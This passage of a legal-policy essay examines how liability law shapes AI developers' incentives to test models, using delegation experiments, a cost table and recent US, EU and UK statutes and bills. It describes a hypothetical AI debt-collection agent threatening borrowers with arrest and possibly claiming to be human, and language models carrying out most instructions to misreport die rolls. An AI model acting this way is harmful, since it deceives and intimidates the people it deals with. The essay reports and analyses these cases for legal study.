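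Deciders who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When they left the choice to a delegate who chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points, and the delegate lost 3.96. Deciders seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when somebody could punish them, compared with only 17% when nobody could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

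In another version, the decider could leave the choice to a die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. Deciders lost 2.98 points when the die produced that split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Delegating to the die reduced punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person reduced it by more than two-thirds. It is not obvious whether an AI agent is more like the die or the person. If jurors see the agent as a machine that someone chose to set going, the lender will probably avoid less blame than if it had hired a human collector, but it may still avoid some.

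### Vague instructions to a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested delegation to software. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so always reporting a six earned 60 cents. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

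Among people who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. The figure was about 75% for those who wrote rules, 50% for those who chose examples and 15% for those who used the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose to report for themselves instead, and those who delegated showed almost the same pattern.

The 15% probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

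In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a human or a language model. In the die game, they asked the model to cheat about as often as they asked the human, and in a game about paying tax, only slightly more often. This suggests that vagueness mattered more than the use of a machine. But humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60% to 95%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was a blunt ban on misreporting the particular game's results, added to the end of the user's instructions, which worked better than general reminders about honesty. That supports the borrowers' argument that the software firm should have specifically banned its phone agent from mentioning arrest.

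### What the games leave out

Nobody in these experiments ran a company, consulted a lawyer or risked a lawsuit. In Zurich, the decider earned an extra 12 Swiss francs from the unfair split. A manager may have a bonus or a career at stake, which could make ignorance more tempting, but also has colleagues who may object and customers who may leave.

Information in the wiggle-room games was free, so refusing it was evidence of a guilty motive. Skipping a real evaluation is weaker evidence, because evaluations cost money and delay releases, and a company may only want to avoid the expense and delay. The Zurich students could also punish whomever they liked, while in court a judge can order a company to hand over its emails and tell jurors which facts matter. The experiments make it plausible that managers welcome an excuse not to know, but they can't show how much the law adds to that temptation.

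### How a test helps the other side

Ramakrishnan argues that the law gives companies a good deal more reason not to look for dangers in their products. They already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news, and the prospect of a lawsuit adds another. A test report can help a plaintiff prove that the model was capable of causing her injury and that the developer knew of the danger, which may justify punitive damages. Wendy Wagner made a similar argument about toxic chemicals in 1997. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is more serious for AI, partly because regulators push carmakers and chemical companies to investigate risks, and partly because so much of the expertise is in the companies that build the models.

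Testing can also help the defendant. In its answer to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI relies on "thorough testing" of GPT-4o, the model he used, including tests related to users' mental health. His parents allege that the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week to release the model before a Google product. Both sides evidently expect jurors to care how much testing the company did, as a negligence rule ought to make them.

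Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be a partial solution at best, even though a developer would pay whether or not it knew of the risk. Juries would still award more against a company that had ignored a warning. And if a plaintiff no longer has to prove carelessness, causation becomes the main thing left to prove, so a report that helps her prove it is even more damaging to the company.

### When moderation created liability

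American internet law began with a version of this problem. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a bulletin board called Money Talk. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of the post because it claimed to control what appeared on its boards, screened messages for offensive language and had board leaders who could delete them. Four years earlier, a federal judge had excused a rival, CompuServe, which had not reviewed the newsletter at issue and had no reason to know what it contained. A service that tried to remove libel therefore took on more risk than one that didn't. (Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the anonymous user had a point.)

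Congress responded in 1996 with section 230, which overrode the Prodigy decision and also protects good-faith decisions to remove material. A federal appeals court read the statute broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Kenneth Zeran had complained repeatedly about hoax advertisements that gave his phone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. The court held that AOL was not liable even for posts it knew about. It reasoned that if services were liable for posts they knew about, they would investigate less to avoid learning of more. Under that reading, section 230 removed the legal penalty for looking, but it also removed most of the legal pressure on services to act on what they found.

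The European Union made a narrower change. Under its Digital Services Act, a service that hosts users' content does not lose its protection from liability merely because it searches for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith. It can still be liable if it knows of illegal material and leaves it up.

Since 1998, copyright law has tried to reward internet providers for acting against infringement by limiting their liability if they adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor warned in *Cox* that this safe harbor loses its force under the majority's ruling. Stanford's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) summarizes that ruling as limiting contributory liability to inducement and services tailored to infringement. A provider with almost no liability has little reason to qualify for protection from it. But *Cox* does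 not repeat the mistake of the Prodigy decision, because a provider can now read every notice without becoming liable for what it learns. It still saves money if it doesn't read them.

### The cost of running a test

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a model before release. In this invented example, there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cost its users $60 million. A test costs $1 million and always finds the flaw. Fixing it costs another $5 million and reduces the harm to $15 million.

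Without the test, the expected harm is $6 million. With it, the expected total is $3 million: $1 million for the test, $0.5 million for the fix and $1.5 million in remaining harm. Society is better off if the developer tests, but the developer's own costs depend on the liability rule and on how many victims can trace their losses to the model. The table assumes that all victims can do so if they have the test report, and that either 60% or 20% can if they don't.

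| Rule | No test, 60% of losses traced | No test, 20% traced | Test and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew of the flaw | $0 | $0 | $3.0 million |
| Negligence | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Strict liability | $3.6 million | $1.2 million | $3.0 million |
| Knowledge rule plus a duty to test | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $3.0 million |

The negligence row assumes that a court would find a developer careless for skipping the test, and would excuse one that ran it and fixed the flaw. In the last row, a regulator catches half of the developers that don't test and fines them $10 million each.

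Not testing is always cheaper under the knowledge rule. Under negligence, it is cheaper only if victims could trace less than 25% of their losses without the report, and under strict liability only if they could trace less than 50%. If they could trace 40%, a developer would test under negligence but not under strict liability, because under strict liability it would also pay for the harm that remains after a careful fix. This result depends on the report making losses easier to trace. If victims could trace 40% with or without it, testing would be cheaper under strict liability too, costing $2.1 million instead of $2.4 million.

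The fine works regardless of what victims can prove, as long as the regulator catches at least 30% of violators. But a developer could satisfy a loosely worded duty to evaluate with a $100,000 test designed to find nothing, which would cost less than a real one. Laws that require evaluations therefore have to address their quality.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could allow extra damages against a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In the 20% column, doubling the damages would raise the cost of not testing to $2.4 million, making testing the cheaper choice under negligence but not under strict liability. He also suggests extra damages for developers that don't hire independent evaluators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. He doubts these changes would be enough, because any exposure to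 liability gives developers some reason not to look. He wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

The table also assumes that the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. Spending $10 million on safety would reduce the risk to 1%, $50 million would reduce it to 0.5%, and $200 million to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the company can lose only its $5 billion, so moving from the $10 million program to the $50 million one would cost it $40 million more but reduce its expected losses by only $25 million. He argues that negligence gives the company a reason to spend more, since a careful company may owe nothing. His figures support this for the $50 million program, if a court would accept it as reasonable care. But the company would have no financial reason to spend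 $200 million, even if doing so removed all its liability, because its expected loss under the $10 million program is only $50 million.

### What pushes companies to look

Willful blindness is supposed to remove the advantage in the table's top row, but it would rarely do so before release. The doctrine wouldn't apply to this developer because a 10% chance of a flaw is not a high probability. Even if it did, courts would have to find willful blindness more than 83% of the time before testing became cheaper than not testing, assuming victims could trace 60% of their losses. The doctrine becomes more useful once complaints arrive and someone at the company has reason to believe them.

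Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they have to pay. A developer whose safety staff resign and describe the tests it skipped may suffer that damage without any verdict. But the same concern can make a company reluctant to commission a test whose results might leak. Outside testers could examine the models instead, but they depend on developers for access, and Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the testing organizations and still work there.

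The UK's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business buying insurance to disclose what a reasonable search of the information available to it would reveal. The lender would therefore have to search its unread complaints, because it already has them. The Act would not require it to run a test, and a business that tests and finds a serious flaw would have to disclose it and would probably pay a higher premium.

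Lawmakers could protect the results of good-faith tests instead. In the table, keeping the report out of court would only halve the cost of testing under the knowledge rule, from $3 million to $1.5 million. It would also take away a plaintiff's best evidence. The borrowers' case against the developer, for example, depends heavily on the test that found threats in 3% of simulated calls. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains a sensible compromise. Since 1996 it has protected the results of a lender's voluntary tests for discrimination, but only if the lender takes appropriate corrective action when a test shows a likely violation. A rule like that would not protect a developer that found a flaw and released the model unchanged.

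Pressure on companies to look also does harm when it leads them to watch their users. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they would never act on, and some would stop if they expected an employee to read the conversation or call the police. The Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general duty on online services to monitor what their users store or send. A duty to test a model before release raises few of these problems. If the software firm had used actors or another AI system to play borrowers who had lost their jobs, it would have heard the agent threaten them and would not have had to record any real customers.

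## Statutes and bills that change what must be proved

Courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, but a legislature can order a company to test its phone agent beforehand and can change what a victim must prove afterwards. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Only a few of the new laws affect proof of knowledge or intent, and they do so with opposing effects. Texas wrote an intent requirement into its AI statute, while the European Union now lets a court presume that a product was defective if its maker doesn't hand over evidence.

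### Laws that require intent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main prohibitions are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code. The chapter prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to commit suicide, harm someone else or commit a crime. It also prohibits deploying one "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent. Another ban applies only if a system's "sole intent" is to violate constitutional rights, so it would not cover a developer who also had a lawful purpose.

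None of these bans covers the phone agent's threats, because the agent frightened borrowers without urging them to harm anyone. If it had also told some of them to commit a crime, such as selling a relative's car without permission to repay the loan, the state would have to prove that the lender or the software firm intentionally aimed to encourage that crime. A 30% repayment goal would not prove it. The developer could also rely on a provision that excuses a defendant when "another person uses" its system in a prohibited way.

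Only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of receiving notice avoids a lawsuit. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable.

The chapter is meant to encourage testing. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through adversarial tests, complaints, or through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI. But a company that never looks for violations will seldom have the intent that the chapter requires, so it gets much the same protection without testing. The attorney general can ask for a system's "known limitations", but a company that has learned of none can simply say so.

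Businesses objected that even this standard was too loose. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, told Texas lawmakers that the bill's definition of intent was unclear, and the enacted chapter doesn't define the word. Requiring proof of a demanding mental state protects ordinary firms from large penalties for accidents. This matters because the chapter covers "run-of-the-mill Texas companies" as well as large developers, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out.

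Texas borrowers would do better under the state's older debt-collection law, which was not written for AI but prohibits threats of arrest for nonpayment without proper court proceedings. Like California's, it covers lenders that collect their own loans, and it lets borrowers sue. It has a defense for genuine errors, much like the federal one, but the lender's missing records would make that defense hard to use.

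Colorado's 2024 AI statute would require developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, whatever the developer intended. Legislators postponed it until at least June 2026, and Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March that its practical effect was still unknown.

### Laws that bar blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but it does not change what a plaintiff must prove. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

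The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had avoided liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's failed defense of its chatbot. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and defendants could still rebut them. The enacted law expressly preserves all three kinds of evidence.

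A judge will still have to separate two similar arguments. The law bars the lender from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent decided on the threats by itself, but the lender may still argue that no reasonable lender would have foreseen them. Its lawyers would present the same facts for either argument, including the agent's freedom to choose its own words. If a claim requires knowledge, the lender may also answer that nobody there knew. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that the bill would not make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove.

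Utah adopted a similar rule in 2024 through the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149* and has since renumbered it. The current version, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides that it is "not a defense" to a consumer-protection violation that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. The rule applies only to statutes that the state's consumer-protection division enforces. One of them, Utah's main law on deceptive sales practices, lists acts that are deceptive when a supplier does them "knowingly or intentionally". If the lender's staff knew nothing, the rule would not establish that the lender acted knowingly.

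Utah's disclosure rule could be more useful to the state because it doesn't mention knowledge. A supplier using generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it when a person clearly asks. If the law covered the loans, and the phone agent had told 100 borrowers who asked that it was human, fines could reach $250,000 at the maximum of $2,500 each. Without recordings, the state would have to rely on the borrowers' memories to prove what the agent said.

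### Rules that shift the burden of proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by holding missing evidence against the defendant. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Unlike the American rule on lost electronic records, this presumption doesn't depend on the company's motive.

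A court can order disclosure only of evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The lender never stored its transcripts, so no court could order anyone to disclose them, and the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose would not apply. Two other presumptions might apply. A court presumes a defect when an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage, and a false threat of arrest over an ordinary loan could well qualify. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. In either case, she would first have to convince the judge that she heard the threat.

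Manufacturers have a defense if "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because this standard is objective, the defense depends on what a test could have found, not on what the company found. The developer in the phone-agent case could not use the defense for the threats, since its own test had revealed them. A developer that could have run the same test but did not could not use the defense either.

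The directive covers death, injury, "medically recognised" psychological damage, property and personal data. A borrower whose doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder after the threats could claim, but one who lost only $500 or slept badly for a week could not. The directive is aimed at suppliers. The software firm would count as a manufacturer, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component. The lender set the goal and kept the money, but it probably would not be liable under the directive, because choosing a target that the software offers as a setting is hardly a "substantial modification". National negligence rules could still cover the lender.

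However, the suppliers could not use their contracts with each other to defeat a borrower's claim. The directive bars any contract term that limits a company's liability to the injured person, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce that liability. If both suppliers are liable, a court can make either pay the whole amount.

Companies worry that claimants will use disclosure to obtain trade secrets, and that a presumption could lead a court to find a sound product defective. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, lets courts protect trade secrets, and allows the defendant to rebut every presumption. The argument for these rules, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* puts it, is that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them.

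The European Commission had proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would mainly have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output and order disclosure about high-risk systems. The presumptions could have tilted the balance "firmly in claimants' favour", according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*.

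That proposal would have suited the borrowers better, because it covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it, and it did not exclude financial loss where national law allowed such claims. It would also have made causation easier to establish. If reviewing the calls would have stopped only 40% of the threats, no borrower can show that review would probably have stopped the threat they received. Under the proposal, a court that found proof too difficult could have presumed the causal link, and the lender could then have used the 40% figure to try to rebut it.

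The Commission abandoned its AI liability proposal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The official notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Parliament's consumer-protection committee had called the law premature and unnecessary, although a study for another committee had recommended extending it to general-purpose models. An EU victim who lost only money, or whose complaint is against the company that used the system, therefore still depends on her own country's ordinary law.

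### Bills that drop or supply the mental state

In the United States, the closest counterpart to the EU directive is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. Victims could also sue over a defective and unreasonably dangerous system without proving that the developer was careless. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury and psychological anguish, which would remove the largest obstacle to the borrowers' claim against the developer. But a company that only deploys a system would be liable mainly if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it. The lender did neither on the known facts, so the borrowers would have to sue it under another law.

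A Rhode Island bill, introduced by Senator Victoria Gu in 2025, would make a developer strictly liable to people other than the model's user when the model does something that would be negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. Where the wrong requires a state of mind, the court would presume that the model had it. The bill would not make the developer liable if the user, or a firm that adapted the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

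In the phone-agent case, this condition could make the developer's liability depend on whether it shared its 3% result. If it kept the result to itself, the lender and the software firm might not have foreseen the threats, and the developer would have to pay the borrowers. If it sent the result to the lender and the firm, they could have foreseen the threats, and the developer would not be liable. The condition therefore gives developers a good reason to disclose bad results, which few existing doctrines do. It would also encourage them to send customers so many warnings that nearly everything became foreseeable, so a court would have to ask whether a warning was specific enough to act on.

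Critics of both bills can say that a careful developer would pay for behavior it had no practical way to prevent, and that a model has no state of mind for a court to presume. But the presumption depends only on what a jury would conclude about a human collector who made the same threats, so no one has to settle whether a model has a mind. The first objection is a familiar one to strict liability, which Gabriel Weil defends for the most dangerous systems because he thinks companies should pay for the unusual risks they create.

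Neither bill has become law. The AI LEAD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Crimes committed on a company's behalf

Under the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization is criminally liable if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone in charge knew. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had procedures that were "reasonable in all the circumstances" to prevent fraud. The offense took effect on 1 September 2025 and is modeled on earlier ones for bribery and for helping others evade tax. It covers organizations that meet two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets.

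The offense works well against a company that uses a vendor to avoid blame. Suppose a manager at the software firm noticed the threats and kept the agent running because they brought in money for the lender. If that amounted to fraud, and he or his firm was performing services for the lender, the lender could be guilty if it was a large British company, even though nobody there had heard of him. To defend itself, it would need evidence of its precautions, so skipping tests and deleting records would hurt its case.

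The failure-to-prevent offence works badly against a company that delegates only to software. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be an associated person or commit fraud. If no human involved was dishonest, there is no underlying fraud for the company to have failed to prevent. Parliament could close this gap by treating an agent's conduct as that of an associated person, but it would then have to decide what counts as dishonesty in software.

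Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called on September 8, 2026, for criminal penalties for corporations running chatbots that engage in criminal activity, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). His office was investigating OpenAI over a campus shooting at the time. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, so legislators would have to specify whose mind counts. If the law required no guilty mind, a company with hundreds of millions of users could be criminally liable for one very rare answer. The British defense of reasonable procedures would meet much of that objection. It would also make the case depend on what the company did to prevent such answers, which prosecutors could establish with evidence.

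### Duties to test and report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a false statement about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier-safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

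A developer that has sent the state an assessment of a danger can't later deny knowing about it. If the developer skips a test it promised in its framework, the framework is evidence that it thought the test necessary. As in the expected-cost table, the fine for breaking the promise doesn't depend on whether victims can trace their harm to the developer.

These laws concern catastrophes, so they would not help the lender's borrowers. SB 53's definition includes a model that commits extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, which is close to what the phone agent did. But a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If 2,000 borrowers each lost $500, the total would be $1 million, a thousandth of the damage threshold.

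The EU's AI Act requires more testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", test them adversarially, document the results and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Like the American laws, they target large-scale risks, so a developer might reasonably decide not to test for threats in debt-collection calls.

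A less prominent duty in the same Act fits the phone-agent case better. Nearly every developer of a general-purpose model must give the firms that build on it enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A 3% rate of arrest threats under aggressive targets looks like a limitation, so the developer would have to disclose it to the software firm or risk a fine. The Act doesn't clearly require the firm to tell the lender. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, will require companies that use such systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. But a debt-collection agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the lender could still switch off transcript storage.

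Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, outside organizations that verify developers' work, and emergency orders that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities when catastrophe is imminent.

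Skeptics doubt that legal duties will be effective if companies can choose their own tests. Outside verification is the obvious remedy, but the FRONTIER Act protects the verifiers' independence only by having a congressional watchdog report on it each year. Some companies worry instead that the law would make them produce records that plaintiffs could use against them. That is partly the law's purpose, and a duty that applies to every large developer at least doesn't put the candid ones at a disadvantage.

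### Safe harbors, shields and shared pricing software

Some lawmakers would reward companies for having their AI systems checked. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a "rebuttable presumption against liability" for an AI system certified by a private organization that the attorney general had approved. The bill was in a Senate committee in June 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The borrowers could try to rebut the presumption with the developer's 3% result, but they would first need to obtain it. The bill's weakness is that certifiers would have reason to please the companies they certify. Its defenders could answer that the attorney general chooses the certifiers and that injured people could still sue.

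The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from lawsuits when doctors, lawyers or other professionals use its product with clients. The developer would have to publish documents about how the model works and where it fails, on the theory that a professional who has read them can better prevent harm. Debt collectors would probably not qualify as professionals, so the borrowers' claims would be unaffected. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, so a patient who could have sued for carelessness would instead have to show that somebody at the developer knew of the danger and ignored it.

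In March 2026, the White House proposed a legislative framework that would give developers wider protection from lawsuits and have Congress override state laws on developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Supporters want one set of rules instead of fifty. But if Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them, the developer in the phone-agent case could ignore its own test result without legal consequences.

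Two state laws on pricing software reduce what plaintiffs must show about the users' state of mind. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids companies to use a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's prices. In most cases a plaintiff must still prove an agreement, but the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers residential rents. It applies to landlords who act with "reckless disregard" as well as those who know that the software coordinates prices among competitors, so a landlord who suspected this and chose not to ask the vendor would be at risk.

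Software companies object that such laws could deter sellers from using harmless tools that only track supply and demand. Both statutes limit that risk by focusing on software that several competitors share. They would affect the lender only if the software firm also served the lender's rivals and used their pooled data to recommend, for instance, the same late fee to all of them.

### Whether the state laws will survive

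Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and it has considered doing so for AI several times. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) traces the recent attempts. In November 2025 President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

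In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State lawmakers feared losing the power to protect their residents, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed a few weeks later and would override less state law. A policy director at AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that republishes congressional press releases.

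Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill, but they had published no text by mid-September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting, the September draft would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws. Developers could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The proposed duty concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not replace a state rule about threatening phone calls.

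Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI law by early December 2026. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) argue that the midterm results won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act and the AI LEAD Act would both have to start again in the new Congress.

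The scope of any preemption matters more to the borrowers than whether it happens. A law that displaced only state rules for frontier developers would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which helps the borrowers. A law that displaced state liability for developers, as the White House proposed, could end the borrowers' negligence and product claims against the developer. Their strongest claims are against the lender, under debt-collection statutes in states such as California and Texas that apply equally to human collectors. Neither kind of preemption would clearly affect those claims.
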